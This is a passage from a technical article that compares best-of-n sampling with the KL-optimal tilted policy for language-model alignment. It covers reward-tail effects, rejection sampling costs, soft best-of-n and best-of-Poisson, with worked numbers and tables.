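| 4 | 0.636 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 1.083 | 1.587 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 1.766 | 1.916 | 2.381 | 3.292 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 2.508 | 2.689 | 4.187 | 5.485 |

With exponential rewards, best-of-n captures 66% of the tilted policy's gain at the same KL when n = 2 and 76% when n = 100, but the absolute gap widens from 0.26 to 1.30. The tilted policy can gain more than √(2 KL) here because exponential rewards are not sub-Gaussian. For such tails, Mroueh gives the weaker bound σ√(2 KL) + c·KL, where c is a scale parameter for the tail. With σ = c = 1, this bound is 3.75 at 1.835 nats.

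With exponential rewards, the two forms of the optimization problem also differ in whether a best policy exists. One exists for every finite KL budget, but not when the KL penalty coefficient β is at most 1. A gain of g requires less than g nats of KL divergence, so when β ≤ 1 the objective keeps rising as the policy moves further from π_ref.

Best-of-n captures a larger share of the gain possible at the same KL divergence for some reward distributions than for the normal distribution. It captures all of that gain when the shortfall from the maximum reward is exponentially distributed, a case that Balasundaram and Rameshwar identified. When rewards are uniform over an interval, best-of-16 captures more than 99.9% of it.

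For bounded rewards, Mroueh also tries to bound the distance between the two policies directly. If rewards lie between −M and M, n = e^Δ and the tilted policy has a KL budget of Δ, then

KL(π_n‖π*_β) ≤ √(2π) · (M/β) · (e^(2M/β) − 1) · e^(−Δ/2).

The last factor shrinks as n grows, but a larger budget also requires a smaller β, which increases the other factors. For uniform rewards at n = 16, the bound is about 10²⁰ nats, while the actual divergence is about 0.62 nats. The bound keeps growing with n, but the divergence stays below 0.72 nats for every n.

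### Tails heavier than exponential

A rough calculation shows why the tail of the reward distribution matters. Suppose a policy raises the probability of a reward above a high level t to a small value q. Expected reward rises by about qt, and the divergence is about q·log(q/P(r > t)), where P is the probability under π_ref. If t increases while qt stays fixed, the divergence per unit of reward gained approaches −log P(r > t)/t. For standard normal rewards this is about t/2, so the same gain requires more divergence when it comes from higher, rarer rewards. For exponential rewards with mean 1, it is one nat per unit at every level, and for heavier tails it falls towards zero.

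*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward's tail under the reference decays more slowly than any exponential, policies can reach any mean reward, however high, with arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, if P(r > t) = exp(−√t), the mean under the reference is 2. Raising the probability of a reward above 100 million to one in a million adds at least about 100 to the mean, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. For such tails, the normalizing constant Z is infinite for every β, so no tilted policy exists.

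Best-of-n can't exploit such a tail, because it makes no response more than n times as likely. Its gain is the average of (density ratio − 1)·(r − μ) under π_ref, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that average to the standard deviation of the reward times the square root of the chi-squared divergence:

gain ≤ standard deviation · (n−1)/√(2n−1).

This holds for any reward with finite variance. For n = 16, the limit is 2.69 standard deviations, which is 12.0 in the example above, where best-of-16 gains 11.0. For rewards whose tails decay like exp(−t^θ), as in the example, where θ = ½, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* shows that the gain grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), up to a constant factor.

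The same paper describes a selection rule that returns the best of n draws with probability c/log n and a random one otherwise. The resulting policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most c for every n, but if θ is below 1, its expected reward grows without limit as n increases. In the example, a policy that returns the best of a million draws with probability 1/7 and a random one otherwise has a KL divergence of at most 1.831 nats and gains about 29.5 in expected reward, nearly three times as much as best-of-16.

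A language model with a limit on response length has finitely many responses and therefore a highest reward, so the infinite optimum is an idealization. The true optimum could still be far above best-of-n if a few rare responses had enormous scores, but measurements give little sign of this. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards looked approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. Because random sampling seldom reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. A policy that returned the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These are small models from several years ago, but the 2026 paper *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* still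 describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### Dividing the divergence among prompts

With many prompts, best-of-n can also lose reward because a single n produces nearly the same divergence on every prompt, unless ties or repeated responses are common. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, a single β produces more divergence on prompts whose rewards vary more. If a prompt's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the divergence is σ²/(2β²), so a prompt with three times the standard deviation gets nine times the divergence.

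*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives the same expression for all sub-Gaussian rewards. It is the average divergence that maximizes σ√(2 KL) − β KL, the upper bound on the reward gain minus the KL penalty. The optimal policy's own divergence may differ from this value but is never more than four times it, because beyond that point the penalty exceeds the largest possible gain.

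Dividing the divergence unevenly across prompts is efficient because, at the optimum, a small increase in divergence raises reward by the same amount per nat on every prompt. Under best-of-n, it would raise reward more on prompts with a wide spread of rewards. Suppose rewards are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half.

| Policy | KL, narrow prompts | KL, wide prompts | Average gain |
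|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 on every prompt | 1.835 | 1.835 | 3.53 |
| Tilted, equal KL on every prompt | 1.835 | 1.835 | 3.83 |
| Tilted, single β | 0.367 | 3.303 | 4.28 |
| Best-of-3 on narrow, best-of-68 on wide | 0.432 | 3.234 | 3.97 |

Best-of-16 achieves 92% of the possible gain on each prompt taken separately, but only 82% of what a single β achieves across prompts at the same average divergence. For normal rewards, the extra loss multiplies the gain by the mean of the prompts' standard deviations divided by their root mean square, which here is 2/√5 ≈ 0.894. This factor is 1 when all prompts have the same standard deviation, so dividing the divergence evenly among them then loses no reward.

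Varying n across prompts recovers most of the loss, but the result in the last row of the table takes 35.5 draws per prompt on average. The benefit is smaller when the limit is on computation instead of KL divergence. If a narrow prompt and a wide one share 32 draws, the best split gives 9 to the narrow prompt and 23 to the wide one, which raises the average gain from 3.53 with an even split to 3.64.

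Using the same n for every prompt can be more wasteful when rewards are pass/fail. *AdaBoN* (2025) considers two prompts with pass rates of 95% and 5% and a total of 50 draws. An even split passes 1.72 prompts in expectation, since most of the 25 draws on the easy prompt are unnecessary. A two-stage procedure that first tries a few draws on each prompt and then assigns the rest passes 1.87.

All of this assumes that a point of reward is worth the same on every prompt. If a reward model spreads its scores more widely on one kind of prompt without larger differences in quality, KL-regularized RL with a single β moves further from the reference policy on those prompts for no real benefit, while best-of-n with a single n is unaffected.

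### Choosing between expected reward and win rate

Expected reward is the right measure when the score has a meaningful unit, such as tests passed or minutes saved. Best-of-n should then be compared with the tilted policy, and the shortfalls in the tables are real losses.

When comparisons give only the order of the responses, win rate is the better measure, as Gui and colleagues argue. Such comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, and the examples above show how much the results for expected reward depend on it. A strictly increasing function can turn normal rewards into exponential ones or into log quantiles without changing which response best-of-16 returns. The same policy then achieves 92% of the possible gain in expected reward with normal rewards, 72% with exponential rewards and 100% with log quantiles, while its win rate stays the same. Using win rate also avoids the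 question of how to divide the KL divergence among prompts, because the policy with the best win rate has the same divergence on every prompt.

Noisy comparisons are an intermediate case because they give the reward a scale if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The tilted policy's higher expected reward is then a real advantage, but labellers' choices may barely reflect it. With normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1 and a divergence of 1.835 nats, labellers who follow the model would prefer responses from either the tilted policy or best-of-n to the reference policy's about 81% of the time. The probability that labellers prefer a response levels off as its reward advantage grows, so the tilted policy's very high rewards add few wins.

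## Can one sample exactly from the KL-optimal policy, and at what cost?

Rejection sampling can sample exactly from the tilted policy π*_β if one knows the highest reward any response can get. The average number of draws it needs from π_ref equals the largest ratio of the tilted policy's density to π_ref's. Depending on the upper tail of the rewards, that number can be about the same as best-of-n needs for the same KL divergence, in the thousands, or infinite.

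### Rejection sampling

Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace the method to John von Neumann, who published it in 1951. With r_max as the highest possible reward, the steps are:

1. Draw a response y from π_ref.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β).
3. If it is rejected, discard it and start again.

A response with the highest reward always passes. One that scores β lower passes 37% of the time, and one that scores 3β lower passes 5% of the time.

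The probability that a single attempt draws y and accepts it is

π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) = π*_β(y) · Z · exp(−r_max/β).

The factor Z·exp(−r_max/β) is the same for every response, so accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly. Summing over all responses shows that this factor is also the probability that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of draws is therefore

M = exp(r_max/β)/Z,

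which is the density ratio π*_β(y)/π_ref(y) of a top-scoring response. Running the sampler doesn't require knowing Z.

*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) calls this a folklore result. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that papers on training language models usually use "rejection sampling" to mean something else, namely fine-tuning on the responses that a reward model scores highest.

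### The cost when the reward is the quantile

Suppose the reward is the quantile u, so that r_max = 1, and let 1/β = 10. Then Z = (e^10 − 1)/10 ≈ 2,202.5 and M ≈ 10.0. The tilted policy has a KL divergence of 1.303 nats and a win rate of 0.900. Best-of-9 has the same win rate to three decimals and a divergence of 1.308 nats. Exact sampling therefore gives a divergence 0.005 nats lower but takes one more draw on average.

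The comparison is similar for other values of n. Matching the divergence of best-of-8 takes 9.05 expected draws, and matching best-of-16 takes 17.03.

Nobody knows the exact quantiles of a real model's responses, but a sampler can compare responses instead. For each candidate, it picks a random number K from a Poisson distribution with mean 10, draws K more responses from π_ref, and accepts the candidate if it outscores them all. Without ties, a candidate at quantile u passes with probability u^K, and averaging over K gives exactly exp(10(u − 1)), the acceptance probability required for exact sampling. If each test stops at the candidate's first defeat, an accepted response takes about 39 draws in total on average. Best-of-Poisson, a randomized variant of best-of-n from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), comes very close to the same policy with far fewer draws.

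### No exact method uses fewer draws

If a procedure draws responses from π_ref one at a time, stops at some point, and returns one of them, it can return y only if it has drawn y. The probability of returning y is therefore at most the expected number of times y is drawn, which by Wald's identity is π_ref(y) times the expected number of draws. So no response's density ratio can exceed the expected number of draws. The tilted policy gives its top-scoring responses a ratio of M, so sampling from it exactly in this way takes at least M draws on average, and rejection sampling achieves this minimum.

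Best-of-n can achieve it too when rewards are pass/fail. In the earlier example where 10% of programs pass their tests, best-of-8 returns a passing program with probability 0.5695, so M = 0.5695/0.1 = 5.695. Stopping at the first pass doesn't change best-of-8's output distribution, and it reduces the average number of draws from 8 to 5.695, which equals M.

The returned response's position in the sequence of draws can be much smaller than M. *A note on shifting distributions via Poisson races* (Yehudayoff, 2026) analyses a method that assigns each draw a random arrival time, with gaps that average 1. The method divides each time by the response's density ratio and returns the response with the smallest result. The expected position of that response is at most 1 plus the average squared density ratio under π_ref. For normally distributed rewards and a tilted policy with the same divergence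 as best-of-16, this bound is about 40. But normal rewards have no maximum, so M is infinite, and no finite number of draws can rule out a smaller result from a later draw.

### What makes exact sampling hard in practice

The highest reward is usually unknown. Setting r_max too high by d keeps the output exact but multiplies the expected number of draws by exp(d/β). At β = 0.5, an excess of one point requires 7.4 times as many draws on average.

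A small β also requires more computation, because M rises towards 1 divided by the total probability of the top-scoring responses as β shrinks. This limit can be extremely large for long responses. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* notes that β is often small in practice, so practitioners use methods like best-of-n, which always keep a fixed fraction of the draws.

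The number of draws needed for exact sampling also varies by prompt. Suppose rewards are normal up to a ceiling four standard deviations above the mean. Exact sampling then takes about 33 draws on a prompt where the standard deviation equals β, and about 408 on one where it equals 2β.

The running time is random even for a single prompt. When M = 10, about one request in 20 needs more than 28 draws and one in 100 more than 43. Best-of-9 always takes nine draws, which can run in parallel.

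### When the assumed maximum is too low

If the sampler uses a value r̂ below the true maximum reward, the formula gives acceptance probabilities above 1 for responses that score higher than r̂, so the sampler accepts all of them. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) call this quasi-rejection sampling and derive its output distribution in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*. Here, that distribution is exactly the tilted policy for a clipped reward, in which every score above r̂ is replaced by r̂. Its total variation distance from the intended policy is at most the intended policy's probability of a response scoring above r̂.

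The table shows the effect for normal rewards with standard deviation 1 and 1/β = 1.916, which gives the unclipped policy the same divergence as best-of-16.

| Cap (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected draws | KL | Reward gain | Highest possible gain at that KL | Total variation distance from the unclipped policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 | 1.142 | 1.458 | 1.512 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 53.9 | 1.603 | 1.776 | 1.791 | 0.067 |
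| 4 | 342 | 1.798 | 1.895 | 1.897 | 0.008 |
| None | infinite | 1.835 | 1.916 | 1.916 | 0 |

A sampler with a low cap approximates the unclipped policy poorly, but it still trades reward against KL reasonably well. With the cap at 2, it gains more reward than best-of-8 (1.458 against 1.424) at a lower divergence (1.142 nats against 1.204), but needs 2.5 more draws on average. At higher caps, most of the draws go towards getting the proportions right among very rare responses.

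Eikema and colleagues estimate the acceptance rate and the distance from the target using the draws, weighted by their density ratios. These estimates can be too optimistic because the draws may include none of the rare top-scoring responses.

They also reduce the number of samples needed by drawing from a proposal distribution closer to the target than the original model is. To make GPT-2 write passages containing the word "Wikileaks", they tried proposals from GPT-2 with a suitable prompt and from a fine-tuned copy. The largest ratio between target and proposal then determines how many samples must be drawn on average for each one accepted. The acceptance test also needs each response's probability under both the original model and the proposal model, whereas with π_ref as the proposal it needs only the reward.

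### When the number of draws is limited

Another way to limit computation is to stop after a fixed number of draws. *Energy-Inspired Models* (2019) describes a version in which the sampler makes at most n draws and returns the last one unconditionally if it has rejected all the earlier ones. The output comes from π_ref with probability (1 − 1/M)^(n−1) and from the tilted policy otherwise. In the quantile example with M = 10, a limit of 20 draws means that 13.5% of responses come from π_ref, which lowers the win rate from 0.900 to 0.846.

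*Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024) points out that if all n draws fail the test, which one is returned does not affect the distribution. This is because the rejected draws are interchangeable until their rewards are compared.

### How many draws a given error needs

Block and Polyanskiy ask how large n must be for a selection from n draws to have a distribution within total variation distance ε of a target. If the target's density is at most M times that of the distribution being sampled, rejection sampling accepts at least one of M·log(1/δ) draws with probability at least 1 − δ. For M = 10 and δ = 0.01, that is about 46 draws.

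When the density ratio has no useful bound, one can cap it, as in quasi-rejection sampling, and use a divergence to bound the probability lost above the cap. If the chi-squared divergence is χ², about χ²/ε draws are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If only the KL divergence is known, the number of draws grows like exp(KL/ε), up to a constant in the exponent. Lower bounds nearly match these numbers, so no other selection rule would do much better in the worst case.

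The worst case can require far more draws than the typical one. For the quantile example and an error of 0.1, the KL guarantee requires more than 10^22 draws, but 20 are enough. Yet a policy with a similar divergence can need very many draws. Suppose π_ref gives one response a probability of one in a million and the target gives it 10%, leaving the other responses in their original proportions. The divergence is only 1.06 nats, less than that of best-of-7. But selecting from n draws returns that response with probability at most n in a million, so even an error of 0.05 takes at least 50,000 draws. Exact rejection sampling takes 100,000 on average.

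For a given tilted policy π*_β, the error of any method that selects from n draws is at least the sum of the amounts by which π*_β(y) exceeds n·π_ref(y). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this sum to analyse best-of-n and a pessimistic form of rejection sampling for language models. In the normal example above, the error is at least 0.18 with 16 draws and 0.035 with 100.

### Samples for training

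Exact or nearly exact samples are also useful as training data, where the extra sampling is done only once. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, note that methods like DPO should ideally learn from pairs of responses drawn from the optimal policy, but normally use pairs that people have already labelled. They sampled 64 candidates per prompt from a fine-tuned model and used rejection sampling to keep eight. In place of r_max, they used the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. A reward model then labelled pairs of the kept responses for training.

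The distribution of the kept responses approaches the tilted policy as the number of candidates grows. With 64 candidates, no response can be kept at more than 64 times its reference probability, so the approximation is poor if M is much larger than 64. At very small β, the method keeps the eight highest-scoring candidates, and at very large β it keeps a random eight. Liu and colleagues tried β = 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on Reddit summaries, and 0.5 worked best.

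When a model was trained with the DPO loss on the existing pairs, a PaLM 2-L judge preferred its summaries to the dataset's own in 67.7% of cases. This rose to 69.0% with unfiltered samples labelled by the reward model and 71.9% with rejection sampling. For dialogue, the figures were 24.0%, 39.6% and 41.0%, so most of the improvement came from labelling new samples rather than from the rejection step. Human raters comparing the three dialogue models saw a larger difference, choosing the one trained with rejection sampling 31% of the time, against 22% for unfiltered samples and 15% for existing pairs.

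*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) considers a learner that must estimate an unknown reward from noisy feedback on its own samples. In each round, the learner draws from the tilted policy for its current estimate. In standard models with β fixed, its total shortfall in the KL-regularized objective grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, while the usual bounds for finding the single best action grow with the square root. The analysis assumes the learner can sample from a tilted policy, so it does not count the extra draws that rejection sampling would require.

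### Sampling token by token

A model could sample without rejection if it had the right value function for partial responses. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes this function, V, which gives the average of exp(r(y)/β) over completions of a partial response sampled from π_ref. The model multiplies each possible next token's reference probability by V after adding that token, and divides by V before adding it. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and leave the tilted policy, π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so a single pass gives an exact sample.

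The hard part is then computing V, which equals Z for the empty response. A learned V has errors, and the paper studies correcting for them by backtracking, in which the model undoes recent steps and tries again. Even a perfect version of Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorer would not give exact samples this way, because it estimates the average reward instead of the average of exp(r/β).

When the output is a single token, one can directly compute the tilted probability of every token in the vocabulary. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) notes that no direct exact method is available for longer reasoning steps and uses soft best-of-n as an approximation.

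### Threshold sampling

A simpler procedure, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, draws from π_ref until a response reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a share w of reference responses reach the threshold, this takes 1/w draws on average. The output distribution is π_ref restricted to the passing responses, so its KL divergence from π_ref is log(1/w). The win rate against π_ref is 1 − w/2. A random reference response falls below the threshold and loses with probability 1 − w. Otherwise, it has the same distribution as the returned response and wins half the time.

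The table compares threshold sampling with the other two procedures, assuming no ties and, for rejection sampling, known quantiles.

| Procedure | Expected draws | KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold sampling, w = 0.30 | 3.3 | 1.204 | 0.850 |
| Best-of-8 | 8 | 1.204 | 0.889 |
| Rejection sampling from the win-rate optimum | 9.05 | 1.204 | 0.890 |
| Threshold sampling, w = 1/8 | 8 | 2.079 | 0.938 |

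Threshold sampling has the lower win rate at equal KL divergence because it treats a response that barely passes the same as the best one.

However, no procedure with the same expected number of draws gets more expected reward from a prompt than threshold sampling. With k expected draws, a procedure can make a response at most k times as likely, so the best it can do is make the top 1/k of responses k times as likely, as threshold sampling does. The threshold has to suit the prompt, because a single threshold for all prompts may be trivially easy to meet on some and impossible on others, where the procedure would never stop.

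The number of draws, T, also gives an estimate of the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T−1), or zero if the first draw passes, is correct on average. If a response passes on the fourth draw, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 nats. The term 1/k appears in the sum only if the first k draws all fail, which has probability (1−w)^k, so the sum averages (1−w) + (1−w)²/2 + (1−w)³/3 + …, which is the series for log(1/w). The standard deviation of a single estimate is at most π/√6 ≈ 1.28 for any threshold, so averaging 165 runs brings the standard error below 0.1.

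## Can randomized versions of best-of-n come closer to the KL-optimal policy?

Yes, two methods do. Soft best-of-n picks among the n draws at random, favouring higher rewards, and approaches the tilted policy for the original reward as n grows. Best-of-Poisson keeps the highest-scoring draw but makes n random, and one version gives exactly the policy with the highest win rate for its KL divergence. Unlike ordinary rejection sampling, neither method requires knowing the highest possible reward.

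### Soft best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* introduces a procedure that draws n responses from π_ref and returns response i with probability

exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β).

If three draws have rewards 0, 1 and 2, β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. At β = 0.2, the draw with reward 2 has probability 0.993. As β falls to zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. As β grows without limit, it picks uniformly among the draws, which is the same as sampling from π_ref.

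For fixed β, the limit as n grows is the tilted policy. By symmetry, the probability of returning y is n times the probability that the first draw is y and wins, so

π_{n,β}(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · E[1/A],

where A is the average of exp(r/β) over y and n − 1 other draws from π_ref. The tilted policy has 1/Z in place of E[1/A], and A approaches Z by the law of large numbers.

The paper illustrates the benefit with three responses that have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays clearly below the reward frontier until n is around 50. The table compares policies with the same divergence as best-of-2.

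| Policy | KL | Probability of the middle response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.200 | 0.086 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.084 | 0.340 | 0.145 |
| Soft best-of-4, β ≈ 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.234 | 0.173 |
| Tilted, β ≈ 0.61 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.174 |

Much of best-of-2's divergence comes from making the middle response more likely, though that response is hardly better than the worst one. Soft best-of-4 takes the size of the rewards into account and gets 99% of the possible gain, while best-of-2 gets 67%. Soft best-of-4 needs a smaller β than the tilted policy because four draws often don't include the top response.

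### How fast it converges

The main theorem states that

KL(π*_β‖π_{n,β}) ≤ log(1 + χ²/n),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the tilted policy from π_ref. (The paper writes χ² as the squared coefficient of variation of exp(r/β), which is the same quantity.) The proof uses Jensen's inequality twice. First, E[1/A] is at least 1/E[A], which gives

π*_β(y)/π_{n,β}(y) ≤ 1 + (w(y) − 1)/n,

where w(y) is the tilted policy's density ratio. Second, the average of the logarithm of the right-hand side is at most the logarithm of its average. Under the tilted policy, w averages 1 + χ², which gives the bound.

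If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, χ² is at most sinh²(1/(2β)) whatever the reward distribution. This bound is 1.38 at β = 0.5 but about 5,500 at β = 0.1, so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 140 draws in the first case and 550,000 in the second. The paper also gives a simpler sufficient condition: with n draws, the divergence is at most ε if β ≥ 1/log(1 + 4nε). For 100 draws and ε = 0.01, this condition requires β to be at least 0.62.

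For rewards in the same range, the expected reward of soft best-of-n falls short of the tilted policy's by a relative amount of at most

(M − 1)/(M − 1 + n),

where M = exp(1/β)/Z. If the highest reward is 1, M is also the expected number of draws for rejection sampling. With M = 10 and n = 100, the bound is 8.3%. The actual shortfall is only about 0.3% if rewards are uniform.

The paper's 1/n upper bound on the KL divergence is correct but loose, and its own two-response example contradicts its claim that the rate cannot be improved in general. With equally likely responses, rewards 0 and 1, and exp(1/β) = 2, the exact divergence is 0.0566 at n = 1, 0.0146 at n = 2 and 0.0035 at n = 4. It falls by about a factor of four each time n doubles, which is a rate of 1/n². The probabilities are off by amounts of order 1/n, but these errors cancel to first order in the KL divergence because both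 distributions sum to one. The same argument applies to any bounded reward once n is large compared with the density ratios.

### How far it moves from the reference policy

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the divergence from π_ref when rewards lie between 0 and R_max:

KL(π_{n,β}‖π_ref) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1) exp(−R_max/β)) ).

A draw's weight, exp(r/β), is at most exp(R_max/β), and the weight of each other draw is at least 1. So each draw is selected with probability at most 1/(1 + (n−1) exp(−R_max/β)), and the density ratio is at most n times that bound.

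As β falls to zero, the bound approaches log n, which is larger than the formula for ordinary best-of-n by (n−1)/n. As β grows, the bound approaches zero, which is the true divergence in that limit. Between these limits it can be very loose. For soft best-of-4 in the table above, the bound is 1.21 nats, while the true divergence is 0.084 nats.

The bound is still useful for comparing prompts. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the selection, so R_max can be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards for a prompt. With n = 16 and β = 0.5, the divergence is at most 0.19 nats for a prompt whose rewards span 0.1, and at most 2.77 nats for one whose rewards span 5. Soft best-of-n with a single β therefore diverges more on prompts where the rewards vary more, as KL-regularized reinforcement learning does, although its divergence can never exceed log n.

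Aminian and colleagues also bound the divergence between soft best-of-n policies that use the true reward and a proxy, respectively. For large n, the bound approaches (√ε/β)·exp(R_max/β), where √ε is at least the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards on reference responses. The bound rises steeply as β falls, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that sharper selection is more sensitive to errors in the reward model.

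### Long responses

Soft selection still needs a huge number of draws when responses are long. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows this for responses of m independent tokens, as in Yang and colleagues' model, when the reward is the average of the tokens' rewards. In this setting, tilting each token separately gives the same distribution as tilting the whole response, but applying best-of-n to each token gives very different results from applying it to whole responses.

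Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each good with probability ½, and the reward is the share of good tokens. Drawing each token twice and keeping the better one raises the average share to 75% and takes 200 token draws. Only about 2.8 in ten million complete responses from π_ref have 75 or more good tokens, so best-of-n on complete responses needs around 3.5 million samples to find one. In general, the paper shows that for responses of m tokens, the number of complete responses best-of-n needs to raise the average share by ε grows exponentially with mε².

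Soft best-of-n has the same problem because it can't make any response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The tilted policy with an average of 75 good tokens makes a response with exactly 75 of them about 480,000 times as likely. Responses with at least 75 good tokens make up more than half of the tilted policy's output, but soft best-of-n with 48,000 draws would give them at most a tenth of the probability that the tilted policy does.

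The convergence theorem leads to the same conclusion, since the chi-squared divergence for m tokens is (1 + χ₁²)^m − 1, where χ₁² is the divergence for one token. In the example, this is about five billion. The paper makes an algebra mistake and gives the formula as χ₁² raised to the power m, but the number of draws still has to grow exponentially.

Selecting token by token adds computation, because the reward model has to score every candidate token. It also relies on the reward being a sum of local terms. Otherwise, whether a token is a good choice depends on how the response will continue, and the method needs something like Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorer, which introduces errors.

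### Making n random

Randomizing n is a simpler change, because the procedure still returns the highest-scoring draw. If it uses k draws with probability p_k, the quantile of the returned response has density

Σ p_k · k · u^(k−1), assuming no ties.

The win-rate optimum has a density proportional to exp(cu), and the power series of the exponential has only positive coefficients, so some distribution of n must produce it. That distribution is a Poisson distribution with parameter μ = c, conditioned on being at least 1. To sample from it, one draws a Poisson number and tries again if it is zero. The probabilities are p_k = μ^k/(k!(e^μ − 1)), and substituting them gives

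[μ/(e^μ − 1)] · Σ (μu)^(k−1)/(k−1)! = μ·exp(μu)/(e^μ − 1).

This is exactly the win-rate-optimal density, which follows from the result of Gui and colleagues. The average number of draws is μ/(1 − e^(−μ)). This equals the optimal policy's largest density ratio, so it is the minimum for exact sampling.

With c = 10, the conditioned Poisson method takes 10 draws on average and uses only their ranking, while the comparison-based form of rejection sampling takes about 39. The Poisson method also has a more predictable running time. It needs more than 18 draws less than once in 100 requests, while rejection sampling needs more than 43 about once in 100. The Poisson method fixes the number of draws before sampling starts, so they can all run in parallel.

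### The published version of best-of-Poisson

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses a slightly different rule, n = 1 + Poisson(μ), which guarantees one draw without any conditioning. The guaranteed draw has a quantile of at most u with probability u, and all the additional draws do with probability exp(−μ(1−u)). The derivative of the product is the density of the selected quantile:

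(1 + μu)·exp(−μ(1−u)).

Because of the factor 1 + μu, this density is not exactly exponential. The mean quantile, which is also the win rate, is 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ², and the average number of draws is μ + 1.

The paper reports that this policy's KL divergence exceeds that of the best policy with the same win rate by at most 0.007 nats. The paper's own formula gives a smaller maximum gap of about 0.0007 nats near μ = 3.5, where the win rate is 0.793 and the policy uses 4.5 draws on average. The conditioned version reaches the same win rate with 4.66 draws and no excess divergence. Best-of-2 and best-of-4 each have an excess of about 0.02 nats.

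The paper also describes best-of-Poisson as an inference-time approximation to reinforcement learning from human feedback. This holds only if the rewards are uniformly distributed, as the paper assumes, or if the reinforcement learning uses the quantile as its reward, because best-of-Poisson depends only on the ranks of the rewards and not on the gaps between them. With normally distributed rewards and a KL divergence of 1.835 nats, the tilted policy for the original reward raises the mean reward by 1.92 standard deviations, compared with about 1.78 for the win-rate-optimal policy and 1.77 for best-of-16.

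### What each version needs

| Method | Information used | Draws per response | Relation to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Ranks | n | Within 0.9 percentage points of the best win rate |
| Soft best-of-n | Reward values and a choice of β | n | Approaches the highest expected reward as n grows |
| Best-of-Poisson, 1 + Poisson(μ) | Ranks | Random, μ + 1 on average | Within about 0.0007 nats of the win-rate frontier |
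| Poisson conditioned on at least 1 | Ranks | Random, μ/(1 − e^(−μ)) on average | On the win-rate frontier |

The statements about win rate assume no ties in reward. Soft best-of-n requires choosing both n and β, and a β that suits one reward model may not suit another with a different reward scale. Replacing each reward with its estimated quantile removes the dependence on scale, but the target then becomes the policy that is optimal for win rate, which the Poisson methods reach with fewer draws.

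### When finer control is worth the trouble

Finer control over the divergence matters for win rate mainly when the divergence is small. Going from best-of-2 to best-of-3 raises the divergence from 0.193 to 0.432 nats, so under a limit of 0.3 nats, best-of-n can use only two draws, for a win rate of 0.667. The conditioned Poisson method can use the full 0.3 nats and reaches a win rate of 0.717 with 3.1 draws on average. Even choosing between two and three draws by coin flip gives a win rate of 0.708 at 0.293 nats, where the optimum is 0.714. By n = 16, one more draw adds only 0.057 nats, and best-of-n's win rate is already almost optimal for its divergence.

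Soft best-of-n helps more when the size of the reward matters and a few responses score far above the rest. But it sometimes passes over the best response it has drawn, so its expected reward is always lower than that of ordinary best-of-n with the same n, unless all responses score the same. It makes sense only when extra draws take little compute and keeping divergence low is important. With normally distributed rewards, one tilted policy has the same KL divergence from the reference policy as best-of-16. The convergence theorem guarantees that soft best-of-n has a KL divergence below 0.04 nats from that tilted policy, but only with about 1,000 draws.

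Divergence can be harmful because the reward model is unreliable on unusual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rises and then falls as n grows. A setting between whole values of n could help noticeably if accuracy peaks at two or three draws, but not if it peaks at several dozen, where neighbouring values of n give almost the same policy.

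## What remains of these results when the reward model is wrong?

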